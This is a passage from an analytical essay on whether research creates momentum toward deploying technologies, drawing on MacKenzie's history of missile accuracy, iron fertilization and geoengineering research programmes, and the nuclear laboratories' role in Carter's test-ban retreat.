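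He claimed that a trajectory is an institution, like money, which lasts because people expect it to last and have an interest in keeping it going. On this view, a laboratory director who forecasts better missiles also helps to bring them about. But he did not think that believing in a technology was enough to make it work. Many confident technical predictions fail, and the physical world helps to determine which ones can succeed.

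This considerably strengthens Jamieson's side of the argument. If expectations drive a technology, a research programme can create pressure to deploy it merely by making success look likely, even before the programme has a lobby. Rivals, investors and military planners may start to prepare for a technology that nobody has yet decided to use.

The same account also gives a funder grounds for hope. If a trajectory depends on continuing investment, the people behind it could decide to withdraw the money, and an opponent who understands this has less reason to give up. But a pattern can depend entirely on people and still be very hard for any one of them to change. In a bank run, a depositor who knows the bank is sound may still do best to withdraw her savings before everyone else does. Similarly, a manager who dislikes automation may adopt it because he expects competitors to do so.

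How easily people can stop a trajectory therefore depends partly on how many must change course together. Missile guidance had few American customers, and Congress or the Pentagon could have cancelled a programme. But the Soviet Union was also building missiles, so American officials could reasonably fear that stopping alone would leave the United States worse off. MacKenzie's theory explains why stopping was possible, but it doesn't show that any particular official could have done it without unacceptable consequences.

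### Other ways to build a guidance system

MacKenzie's best evidence that other paths were possible is that engineers took some of them, as in inertial navigation for aircraft. Airlines wanted equipment that was cheap, small and reliable, and a drift of about a nautical mile per hour of flight was acceptable. Firms serving that market worked on making the instruments easier to manufacture and maintain, while Draper's laboratory kept pursuing extreme accuracy. Honeywell's electrostatic gyroscope performed better but had little success because the improvement did not justify the cost and trouble of installing it.

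These different priorities in civil navigation still led to plenty of technical progress, including the laser gyroscope, which detects rotation with light instead of a spinning wheel. A prototype worked in January 1963, but developers did not produce a clearly successful practical version until 1975. MacKenzie identifies Boeing's decision to adopt it for the 757 and 767 airliners as the most important step in its acceptance. Nearly all the major suppliers then committed to the technology.

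The US Navy also disagreed with the Air Force about what made a missile good. It designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, to survive a Soviet attack and then destroy cities, so it cared more about reliability and meeting its schedule than about precision. Some engineers proposed a device that would sight on a star during flight and correct the missile's course. The office in charge of the programme resisted, partly because the device would make the missile more complicated and partly because greater accuracy would turn it into a different kind of weapon. The Navy cancelled star-sighting guidance for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, but adopted it for Trident. A later version, the Trident D5, could destroy hardened targets and rivalled the MX.

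The Navy's change of course supports both sides. For years, officials declined an accuracy improvement that engineers were offering, so research did not force them to use it. But the Navy eventually adopted it, partly because of pressure from the Department of Defense and changing ideas about limited nuclear war. The evidence from other countries is also mixed. France and China did not pursue this kind of accuracy, but their smaller forces had little chance of destroying a superpower's missiles anyway. Soviet engineers used different gyroscopes and worked around their weaker computers.

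Britain's purchase of Trident is a clearer case of momentum. In 1980 the British government decided to buy the earlier C4 version of the missile, and a year later it switched to the more accurate D5. *Building the Trident Network* (Mort 2002) recounts that the American decision to move to the D5 meant the C4 production lines would close early. To keep the C4, Britain would have had to buy the missiles sooner and pay to support them alone. It instead bought a capability that its government had said it did not need, and justified the purchase as an economic and operational necessity.

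Trident had plenty of opponents in Britain. Labour and the Liberals both promised to cancel it, and some senior naval officers feared for their own programmes. A group of workers at the Barrow shipyard, which was building the submarines, campaigned for alternative products and set out their ideas in a report, *Oceans of Work*. The yard still launched all four submarines, the last in September 1998, years after the Cold War had ended and under a Labour government. Mort argues that none of this was inevitable and that the official story now omits the opposition. Her history shows that alternatives existed, but it is weaker evidence that they had a realistic chance.

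### Was MacKenzie attacking a weak opponent?

The historian David Edgerton (1993) titled his essay review of the book *Tilting at paper tigers*. Technological determinism was arguably a weak target by 1990. MacKenzie later acknowledged that few academic historians or sociologists of technology still believed in it, but replied that it still shaped how everyone else talked about technology. His example of opponents of accurate missiles who did nothing because they thought the missiles were inevitable suggests that the belief mattered even if scholars had abandoned it.

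A more serious objection is that the United States and the Soviet Union, with different instruments and institutions, both developed missiles accurate enough to threaten hardened targets. Perhaps two nuclear rivals would have wanted such missiles whatever Draper did. MacKenzie can fairly answer that wanting to destroy silos was itself a political choice, which the early US Navy and several other nuclear powers did not make. But his evidence is stronger on how engineers pursued accuracy than on whether the superpowers would otherwise have gone without it.

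MacKenzie also argued that people construct technical facts, including the accuracy of a missile. A realist might reply that where a warhead lands doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The Society for Social Studies of Science gave the book its Fleck Prize, and *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) describes it as a significant contribution to the disputes of the 1990s between scientific realists and social critics of science.

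MacKenzie did not deny that, but he argued that nobody had measured accuracy under wartime conditions. American engineers fired test missiles towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, and had to use models and assumptions to estimate how accurately the same missiles would hit targets in the Soviet Union. Critics disputed those estimates in the early 1980s. The same problem affects any attempt to rule out a weapon on the evidence, because its supporters can question how far a bad test result applies to real use, just as its critics can question a good one.

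He also found that those closest to the research tended to be the most aware of its uncertainties. People who used the results and were committed to the programme were more confident, while outside critics were deeply sceptical. He called this pattern the certainty trough. If it holds elsewhere, it complicates Jamieson's picture of experts talking up their own work. Researchers may know about the faults in their work and admit them to one another, while the managers and officials who rely on that work hear a more confident version.

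### Losing the ability to build a bomb

MacKenzie ended *Inventing Accuracy* with the idea that people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons by dismantling the institutions and skills that sustain them. He and his colleague Graham Spinardi developed this idea in a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They started from tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Such skill can disappear if nobody practises or teaches it, even if libraries preserve the diagrams for centuries. If weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, future designers would have to reinvent much of it after a long enough break, perhaps two generations.

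Their first evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, guessed that three experienced theorists and a similar number of younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The basic physics was largely in place by 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner thought the rest would be easy once the nuclear material was available. But within three years of its founding, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems were in practical engineering.

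MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they considered a prediction fairly good if the explosion's yield came within 25% of it. They relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from nuclear tests. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't. Estimates of the number of such designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from fifty to seventy.

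The spread of the bomb provides a third kind of evidence. Soviet scientists set out to copy an American bomb using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but its attempt at a copy took five years and ended in a different design. A US official reportedly said of Pakistan, which had received a Chinese design, that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try."

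These timings are less conclusive than they look. Nearly all the countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, which took enormous industrial effort, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain and the Soviet Union also came out of the Second World War with fewer resources than the United States. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged these problems and did not claim to have measured the importance of tacit knowledge.

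Many weapons designers also opposed a comprehensive test ban, which gave them a motive to tell interviewers that their judgement depended on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge. So did computer specialists, who might have been expected to say that their programs were good enough. This makes it less likely that the designers invented the claim, though they may still have exaggerated it. Most of the designers had also spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and a cruder bomb might need less skill.

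Even a complete loss of skill would not return the world to 1941, because everyone now knows that a nuclear weapon is possible. Doubt about this discouraged several early programmes. Civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work also use some of the relevant skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore argued that lost skill could slow rearmament and give others time to detect it, but that rearmament could be prevented only if nuclear material were also controlled and countries no longer wanted the bomb.

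Their argument applies most directly to a funder who pays a laboratory to keep a skill alive in case it is needed. The money also keeps deployment within reach, even if the laboratory builds nothing new. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One of them suggested that if the laboratories could no longer carry out tests, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. The record contains no objection from the others. It is hard to know whether they were ready to see their profession end or were warning Washington to let them go on testing.

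## The view that research more often turns people away from a bad technology

MacKenzie explained how people can stop a technology, but they also need a reason to, and on the third view research often gives them one. A proposal tends to look best before anyone has tried it, when its supporters can describe the benefits and nobody has measured the side effects. Once researchers test it, they find the faults, and enthusiasm falls.

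Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker argued for this view in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2021, in an article titled "Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard". A group at Harvard had just postponed an experiment in Sweden that would have released a tiny amount of reflective particles into the stratosphere. Opponents feared that the experiment would be a first step towards deployment, not that it would cause physical harm. Bodansky and Parker replied that past research had not led towards deployment, citing ocean iron fertilization and British climate policy after 2009.

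They also shared the worry that, without research, a desperate government might deploy an untested technique. They called this a "cliff edge" and considered it a worse risk than the slippery slope.

### Iron in the ocean

Large areas of the ocean hold plenty of nitrate and phosphate but few algae, because the water lacks iron. In 1988 the science writer John Gribbin and the oceanographer John Martin proposed adding iron to cool the climate. Algae take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and when they die part of that carbon sinks.

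The plan depends on the carbon sinking deep enough, generally 500 to 1,000 metres, to stay out of the atmosphere for a century or more. Bacteria and small animals consume most of it on the way down. In typical open ocean about 10% reaches that depth, though the share can be five times higher after a bloom of diatoms, which are algae with heavy glassy shells.

In *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) count 13 major field experiments between 1993 and 2009. In each, a ship released 350 to 4,000 kilograms of dissolved iron into its propeller wash, and scientists watched the patch for 10 to 40 days. The largest patches covered about 300 square kilometres. Algae bloomed where the water had lacked only iron.

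The experimenters learned much less about the deep ocean. At least five teams detected carbon sinking out of the surface layer, and estimates ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 tonnes. Only one team had adequate instruments to follow the particles down to 3,000 metres, and it saw some signs that they sank quickly. Even 8,000 tonnes of carbon is only about 29,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, before subtracting whatever returned to the surface. Buesseler and colleagues think that the world needs to remove tens of billions of tonnes a year. The experiments were not designed to approach that scale, but anyone who wanted to rely on the technique had to extrapolate far beyond their results.

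According to Bodansky and Parker, experiments on iron fertilization cast doubt on whether it worked and raised concerns about side effects. Major policy reports became less favourable to it, and funders turned to other ways of removing carbon dioxide. Among experts who favoured using a mix of removal methods, fewer than 10% wanted iron fertilization included.

Buesseler and colleagues read the same experiments differently. They say the teams set out to learn whether iron makes algae grow, and could not have measured how much carbon would stay in the deep ocean. The side effects the teams measured were mild. Other greenhouse gases cancelled roughly 10% or less of the benefit, and the two teams that looked for a toxin made by some diatoms detected none. A larger programme might do more harm, since fertilized algae use up nutrients that would have fed life elsewhere. In one model, continuous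 large-scale fertilization reduced marine biomass off South America by a further 5% by 2100, on top of a 15% loss from climate change.

Ken Buesseler runs Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions (ExOIS), a research consortium that wants to run new trials, so he has an interest in finding the old ones inconclusive. But his point about the instruments is hard to dispute. Scientists failed to show that iron fertilization stored carbon for long, but they didn't show that it doesn't, so it isn't a clear example of a disqualifying finding. In one respect this supports Bodansky and Parker's view, because sponsors backed away without waiting for proof of failure.

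The results may not have been the only reason the earlier iron fertilization trials ended. Curation's *Scientists revive controversial geoengineering technique*, a brief news summary, attributes their end to public backlash and environmental concerns. Governments also adapted the London Convention, a treaty on dumping at sea, to cover iron fertilization. Some sponsors might have left even if the carbon measurements had been better.

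The oceanographers' experience is stronger evidence against a powerful research lobby. Reviews of the field in 2007, 2012 and 2018 encouraged further experiments, but no major experiment followed the last of the 13, in 2009. The oceanographers had a scientific case and many publications but waited more than a decade, whereas the artificial-heart contractors, who had signed contracts and sympathetic senators, recovered their money in about two months.

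### Britain after 2009

In 2009 the Royal Society recommended spending £100 million on geoengineering research in the United Kingdom. A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, the government agreed that it needed more information, and Britain funded three projects on solar geoengineering. The projects ended in 2014, and nothing had replaced them by 2021, when Bodansky and Parker were writing.

Bodansky and Parker considered Britain a good test because Conservatives led its government for most of that period and might have preferred an engineering solution to regulating emissions. Instead, British emissions fell by more than 30% after 2009, and in 2019 Parliament set a legally binding target of net zero. This evidence bears mainly on a different worry, moral hazard, which is that people will cut emissions less if they expect a technical fix. Bodansky and Parker acknowledged that nobody knows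 how far emissions would have fallen without the research.

The British case shows that a funded programme can end without deployment, but not that research findings were the reason. In *Geoengineering Tensions*, Currie argues instead that the subject looked like a "bad bet" to researchers and funders. He thinks the failure of a project as prominent as the SPICE balloon test discouraged other scientists. Before the team cancelled the test, a research council had postponed the launch because there had been too little public consultation, and more than fifty organisations had signed a letter opposing the project. The work also requires several disciplines, and hiring committees often give less credit for papers outside a candidate's own field.

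Jessica Wan, an American climate scientist, says in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that geoengineering had been "pretty taboo for a long time". If the taboo deterred British funders, it could have done so even if the technique worked. Three short projects may also have been too few to create much of a constituency.

### Failed drugs and dismantled bombs

According to Callies, about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development. Many of those later fail in human trials, so the share that reaches patients is even smaller.

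These numbers are good evidence against inevitability, but weak evidence about lobbies. Drug companies study many compounds because they expect most to fail. When a company drops one, its chemists can move to another, so few careers depend on a single molecule. The company also has a financial reason to stop early, since later trials cost more and a regulator can still refuse the drug after them.

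A solar geoengineering company with one product is in a different position from a drug company with many. A fairer test of the lobby theory would compare how drug companies with one promising drug and those with twenty react to similarly bad trial results. Any lobby is also more likely to form late, around a drug that a company has started to sell, so counting early failures can't detect it.

South Africa's decision to dismantle its nuclear bombs, Callies's other example, came at a much later stage of development. After a couple of decades of research, the country had sunk costs, trained staff and a finished product, all of which should produce momentum. No test had shown that the bombs were defective. Historians usually attribute the decision to politics, including the end of the Cold War and the approaching end of white minority rule. The example is better evidence for MacKenzie's claim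 that people can stop a technology than for the claim that research gives them the reason to stop it.

Callies did not expect research to correct itself. He suggested a stage-gate system, in which a regulator has to approve each step, such as the move from the laboratory to a field trial. The World Health Organization had recommended this system for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. He also described a proposal by David Keith and two colleagues for a "blue team" to develop the best version of a technology and a "red team" to look for its faults. At least some researchers would then gain standing by finding a disqualifying fault. Most of all, Callies wanted the public to have a formal role, because insiders might fail to stop research when they should.

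### Why Bellamy and Healey wrote of an "uphill struggle"

*‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (Bellamy and Healey, 2018) reports a one-day workshop in London at which sixteen people close to geoengineering mostly foresaw obstacles. If research builds up pressure for deployment, they might have been expected to foresee rapid progress. The participants included civil servants, research-council staff, academics and a scientist from an environmental group. Most worked in Britain, with others from Germany, Brazil and India.

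The organisers divided them into four mixed groups and gave each group two of four techniques to consider. Two of the techniques remove carbon dioxide, either by burning plants for energy and burying the resulting gas or by capturing the gas directly from the air. The other two reflect sunlight, either by putting particles in the stratosphere or by spraying sea salt into low clouds to whiten them. Two groups considered each technique so that the organisers could compare their answers. Each group drew a timeline for the next twenty years and marked events that might speed up or halt research.

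One group saw very little political lobbying for bioenergy with carbon capture, even though many official climate scenarios assumed it. The group doubted that the technology's small research community could survive a serious setback. Both groups that discussed direct air capture expected it to remain a niche interest until countries agreed on a carbon price. When discussing putting particles in the stratosphere, the groups worried about damage to farming, compensation for countries that lost rainfall, and termination shock.

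Bellamy and Healey concluded that these techniques were hardly closer to being usable than in 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research on them. They described the problem as more of an "uphill struggle" than a slippery slope and wanted governments to encourage research responsibly. But they did not dismiss the slippery slope, and advised keeping the technologies flexible as they developed.

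The workshop collected participants' expectations, and about four people produced each timeline in part of a day. One group expected an effective global carbon price in 2025, which did not happen. Bellamy and Healey said that similar exercises should involve more countries and members of the public. Several participants studied, funded or managed policy on climate engineering. On Jamieson's view, it is unsurprising that a workshop with such participants produced a case for supporting more research.

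A more basic problem is that slow progress doesn't rule out momentum. Hughes thought momentum was weakest at the start, so we would expect a young field to progress slowly. People in a small, struggling programme might also resist bad news. One of the groups thought the objections to stratospheric particles were strong enough to rule them out and doubted that anyone would ever use them. Its members still expected research to continue and thought perhaps it should.

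### Two revivals

Both of Bodansky and Parker's cases have changed since 2021. In spring 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced the 22 projects in its climate-cooling programme. The programme has a budget little more than half what the Royal Society had requested sixteen years earlier, and it includes five outdoor experiments. In one, a team in northern Canada began pumping seawater onto Arctic ice in January 2026 to thicken it, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. Another will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a container, then return the dust for analysis.

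Iron fertilization has also returned, at least as a proposal. Buesseler and colleagues want to add 10 to 50 tonnes of iron to about 1,000 square kilometres of ocean and follow the bloom for longer than three to six months. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Scientists outline case for next-generation ocean iron fertilization field trials* (2026) names the Gulf of Alaska as the preferred site. ExOIS had hoped to raise $160 million.

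Momentum, greater need or new evidence could explain these revivals. If momentum was the cause, the old constituency should have kept up its pressure and eventually won. If need was the cause, interest should have risen as the climate worsened, including in techniques with no shared constituency. If new evidence was the cause, encouraging results should have come before the funding.

New evidence explains the least. In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, Symes (2026) justifies the British programme by citing a lack of reliable data. Scientists have learned about iron fertilization from a volcano that erupted in Alaska's Aleutian Islands in 2008. Its ash fertilized up to two million square kilometres of the Pacific and may have sent 10 million tonnes of carbon out of the surface water. Robotic vehicles also make it easier to follow a bloom for months. These developments help explain why oceanographers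 think they could run a better trial, but they had been asking for one long before.

Greater need for carbon removal fits the timing better. ExOIS's *Fieldwork planning workshop handbook* (2024) refers to "a new urgency" after the UN climate panel's latest report, and Mark Symes, ARIA's programme director, points out that current policies would lead to at least 2.8°C of warming. Sponsors would probably cite need whatever their motives, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. But the oceanographers' requests changed little between 2007 and 2018, while the climate and the demand for carbon removal changed a great deal. Interest has also grown in other methods, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater. Symes did not come from the earlier lobby either, having spent fifteen years working on sustainable fuels.

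There is still some continuity. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, who led SPICE, now has ARIA funding for drones that study volcanic plumes. ARIA's cloud-brightening work on the Great Barrier Reef continues a project that the Australian government started. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026) reports that iron researchers are organising.

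Competition may matter more than these personal links. ARIA justifies public research partly by pointing to the venture capital now entering the field, including the investment in Stardust. Buesseler and colleagues similarly warn that companies could start selling carbon credits for iron fertilization before anyone has done the science. Companies already sell credits for other marine methods, although the oceanographer Galen McKinley says in State of the Planet's *New Report* (2026) that the case for using them at scale requires "evidence we do not yet have". This competition resembles McKinnon's co-ordination effect, in which one group's work gives another a reason to start. This kind of momentum can build across a whole field even if no single laboratory has much political influence.

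Greater need probably explains most of the timing of the revivals, though competition has contributed. The revivals show that a rejected technology can come back. They do not refute Bodansky and Parker, who wanted more research and had said that interest in studying ocean fertilization was reasonable. A funder who rejects a technique because it seems worse than the alternatives may reconsider when the alternatives get worse. A rejection is likely to last only if research finds that the technique cannot work or would be intolerable in any circumstances.

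### Would the new programmes accept bad news?

The new sponsors have made some effort to keep their projects from becoming hard to stop. ARIA says that its results could lead to a decision not to use the techniques, and that it does not fund deployment. The effects of each outdoor experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. An independent committee reviews the plans, though ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision and must publicly explain any disagreement. ExOIS, which does not sell carbon credits, plans to stop a trial if oxygen falls too far or toxins build up.

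The iron plan is less clear about what would count as failure. Its go/no-go criteria require the team to be able to measure the sinking carbon, but they set no minimum amount below which the researchers would give up on the technique. Buesseler and colleagues also chose their site partly because they could expect success there. That is sensible for a first trial, but a good result in the Gulf of Alaska would provide little evidence about the Southern Ocean, where they see the greatest potential.

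The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann raised another objection to ARIA's programme in a 2025 letter to the Guardian, arguing that even small trials might develop a technology that somebody else would use on a large scale. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, reply that well-chosen experiments help to correct climate models. They distinguish these from feasibility tests, which check whether equipment works, but admit that the boundary can be unclear. ARIA's portfolio seems to include both. Exposing dust in a sealed container mainly provides knowledge about particles, while testing seawater sprayers in Britain, which could begin in 2028 at the earliest, would also improve the equipment. If a careful sponsor abandoned the technology after a bad result, a less careful one could still use the improved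 sprayers.

Bodansky and Parker's argument also assumes that the people deciding on deployment will listen to researchers. An ARIA-funded project tested this in three two-day crisis simulations. In these, 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over stratospheric particles. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that none of the three groups agreed on how to govern the technology and that players often ignored the scientific representatives. Some governments in the game also used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Role-play has many of the weaknesses of the London workshop, and real ministers might behave better. But if they behaved the same way, researchers could find a serious fault and still fail to prevent deployment.

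## Did weapons laboratories change decisions or serve them?

The players in ARIA's simulations often ignored the scientists, but American presidents listened to their nuclear weapons designers. From 1957, leaders of the weapons laboratories argued against a comprehensive test ban, a treaty that would forbid all nuclear test explosions, including those underground. Several presidents wanted such a treaty. If Jamieson is right about research constituencies, the laboratories should have been able to keep the tests going against a president's wishes. If laboratories mainly serve other people's decisions, they should have won only when generals, senators or the president already wanted to go on testing.

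Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, designed all American nuclear warheads. Both relied on test explosions to develop new designs, so a test ban threatened much of their work.

### Clean bombs and hidden tests

In 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had helped to found Livermore, met President Eisenhower to argue against suspending nuclear tests. According to DeWitt (1983), a Livermore physicist, they told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in secret. They also said that the United States had to keep testing to develop "clean" bombs with no radioactive fallout, which they expected within seven years. DeWitt noted that 26 years later nobody had built one.

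The forecast helped the laboratories whether or not it came true. Fallout was a major reason the public objected to testing, and Teller and Lawrence proposed more tests as the solution. MacKenzie argued that confident forecasts can bring a technology about by attracting investment. Here the investment continued, but the laboratories did not produce a clean bomb.

According to a *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957), Eisenhower asked that May whether the weapons programme had reached the stage of "overrefining" old types of weapon, but approved it anyway. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the laboratories. His *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957) records that in August Eisenhower did not want to decide on another series of tests without hearing Strauss's view, and then approved the series.

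Teller and Lawrence had gone to the White House to argue against a halt in testing, but in April 1958 Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee gave him the opposite advice. It concluded that an agreement to stop testing would preserve America's technical lead for at least several years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing that autumn, and the pause lasted almost three years.

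The laboratories had more success with the argument about cheating. A bomb that goes off in a large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock less than one packed tightly into the ground, so distant instruments record a weaker signal. One laboratory study suggested that a 300-kiloton explosion in such a cavity, at least twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, might look like a one-kiloton explosion. Some people also worried about secret tests on the far side of the Sun.

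If instruments could miss a large test, inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. According to an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States and Britain asked in April 1963 for seven inspections a year and seven automatic seismic stations. The Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections and three stations. The two sides could not agree, so the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

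DeWitt presents this as a victory for the laboratories. He cites Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy and whose book describes repeated efforts by leading weapons scientists to block the treaty. The scientists' studies gave American negotiators a reason to insist on inspections, but many officials already distrusted the Soviet Union and would probably have demanded some inspections without Livermore's help.

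The studies were partly lobbying, but they also addressed a technical question. Cavities muffle explosions, and a government that relied on a treaty would want to know by how much. In 1983 Milo Nordyke, who ran treaty verification work at Livermore, suggested that a 10-kiloton explosion in a cavity might look like one of 0.2 kilotons, a reduction by a factor of 50. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden thought the Soviet Union could hide no more than two or three kilotons if there were 15 monitoring stations on its territory. The two sides still disagreed, but about much smaller explosions than before.

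Government research had helped narrow the gap. According to a memorandum held by the Hoover Institution, ACDA director William Foster told senior officials that findings from Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, offered some hope of changing the American position on a ban. The government was therefore funding both research that made a ban look more practical and research that made it look less so.

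### What the laboratories had at stake

By 1983 the nuclear weapons complex employed about 35,000 people, according to Major General William Hoover, the Energy Department official in charge of military applications. He told a friendly House subcommittee to think of the complex as a corporation and themselves as its board of directors. He wanted 15% more research and development staff than a couple of years earlier, and more underground tests.

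Hoover's figure of 35,000 included people at the factories and test sites, so most were not researchers. Livermore alone had more than 7,000 employees and a proposed budget of $584 million for 1984. DeWitt argued that an establishment of this size would not stay neutral while elected politicians cut back its work. Teller was also promoting an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which would have needed years of further tests.

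These numbers show how much the laboratories had to lose, but they don't measure influence, because a few trusted advisers can get their way where a large workforce fails.

Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos from 1970 to 1979, thought that trust was what mattered. In *The View from San Diego* (Mulkin), an interview with the laboratory's own magazine, he said that laboratory staff had credibility because everyone knew they had nothing personal to gain. By then he was running a company that built nuclear reactors, and he had noticed that officials were more suspicious of him.

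Agnew had a point, because salaried scientists don't profit from a warhead as a contractor might. But a director can care a great deal about an institution without profiting from it. Jeremy Stone ran the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which supported a test ban. He visited both laboratories in 1978 and wrote about them in the FAS Public Interest Report (1978). Los Alamos had 20,000 people, and 6,000 of them worked at the laboratory. Stone thought the managers there must find it painful to dismiss anyone.

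In a letter to Congressman Jack Kemp that April, Agnew wrote that his most significant reason for continuing to test was to maintain the ability to design and develop nuclear weapons. He also expected that with ample money, no restrictions on materials and enough non-nuclear testing, the laboratories could maintain the existing stockpile for at least ten years, twice the length of the ban Carter was about to propose.

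In public the laboratories relied more on the argument that testing kept the stockpile reliable. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, argued that without nuclear testing nobody could assure the credibility of the American deterrent for long. Parts wear out, and manufacturers stop making them or go out of business. Engineers then have to use slightly different parts, and may need a nuclear test to be sure the bomb still works. Designers also learn from tests when their judgement is wrong. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said much the same.

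Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos for 25 years before Agnew, was among the critics of the argument. He favoured a ban and told Stone that the laboratories could check reliability in other ways. Other people told Stone that the laboratories had never tested weapons picked at random from the stockpile, though they had occasionally tested one after an inspection found a fault. DeWitt thought the designers could make bombs less sensitive to small changes, and that they hadn't done so because they had never seriously expected testing to end. He was probably wrong about the history, because during the pause that began in 1958, American designers worked mostly on weapons they could stockpile with adequate confidence without testing them.

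Los Alamos is also a difficult case for Long and Scott's proposal that an institution with a broad remit can more easily drop one line of work. It had been diversifying since 1970, and by 1978 about half its work was on subjects other than weapons, including energy. Its director still opposed the ban. The head of its weapons programme thought the other work helped him, because it attracted people who then worked on weapons too.

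DeWitt's own career shows that the laboratories were not unanimous, and they did not use every argument available to them. In the early 1980s officials in Washington accused the Soviet Union of breaking an agreed 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. A violation would have been a good reason to distrust a stricter treaty, but Michael May, a former director of Livermore who opposed a test ban, wrote that according to classified documents there was no evidence of one.

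### Carter's retreat

Jimmy Carter called for an end to all nuclear tests within days of taking office in January 1977. That November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave up his demand to exempt explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. According to *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a Columbia University thesis based largely on Carter's presidential papers, American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90–95% of the text by the end of the year. Carter then progressively reduced his demands.

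| Date | The ban Carter wanted |
|---|---|
| 1977 | No end date |
| May 1978 | Five years, with limited testing afterwards unless other checks on the stockpile made it unnecessary |
| July 1978 | Three years, with a similar plan to resume testing, and tiny experiments allowed during the ban |
| September 1978 | Three years, with the treaty to wait for SALT II, an agreement with the Soviet Union limiting long-range nuclear weapons |

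In the summer of 1978 the Energy Secretary, James Schlesinger, took Agnew and Batzel to see Carter. Agnew said they spent almost two hours with Carter and "influenced Carter with facts", so that Carter did not put forward the treaty as he had planned. Agnew told Mulkin, "There's no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around." As evidence, he cited the number of enemies they made on the other side.

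DeWitt quoted Agnew's account, accepted it, and wrote that progress towards a treaty stopped after the visit. Both men had a reason to make the meeting sound important, since Agnew was proud of his influence and DeWitt was arguing that the laboratories had too much of it.

Government records from 1978 suggest that the process was more gradual and that the directors' views reached Carter's advisers well before the summer. In April the British prime minister, James Callaghan, told Carter by telephone that experts in both countries now wanted a few explosions while the treaty was in force to check their stockpiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1978), Carter replied that this would "short-circuit the basic thrust of the treaty" and that nobody had brought the question to him.

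Senior officials discussed a test ban at the White House on 2 May. Neither laboratory director attended, but General David Jones, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed forces), cited them in opposing any ban at that time. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, he was concerned about verification and about the directors' statement that they could not maintain adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing.

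The other officials said they could support a ban of fixed length, as Britain had suggested. Harold Brown, the Defense Secretary, wanted the government to say it planned to resume testing afterwards, partly because this would help the laboratories keep their staff. Agnew and Batzel answered written questions from Carter's staff on 5 May. On 20 May Carter gave up the permanent ban and settled on a five-year one.

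If DeWitt has the season right, Carter made this concession, his largest, before the two directors came to see him, so the meeting cannot have caused it. But their written advice and the generals' use of it probably contributed, because Carter's directive cited the need for confidence in the safety and reliability of the stockpile.

Five years did not satisfy the opponents. *The Test Ban Challenge*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr, 2010), says the laboratory directors, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs complained that Carter had left them out of the decision. At a meeting on 12 June, David Aaron, a White House official, pointed out that Carter had already ruled out explosions in the kiloton range. Schlesinger argued that the choice between three and five years would then matter most for keeping the laboratories' capabilities. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions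 of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Aaron replied that they could ask Carter whether he wanted to reopen the issue.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance tried to keep the test ban at five years. He asked Carter why the government had not been testing stockpiled weapons routinely if such tests were so critical, and observed that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. But Carter accepted three years. He also wrote "ok" on *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, in which Brzezinski allowed experiments with a yield of less than 100 pounds during the ban and told the Senate to expect testing to resume unless studies showed it was unnecessary.

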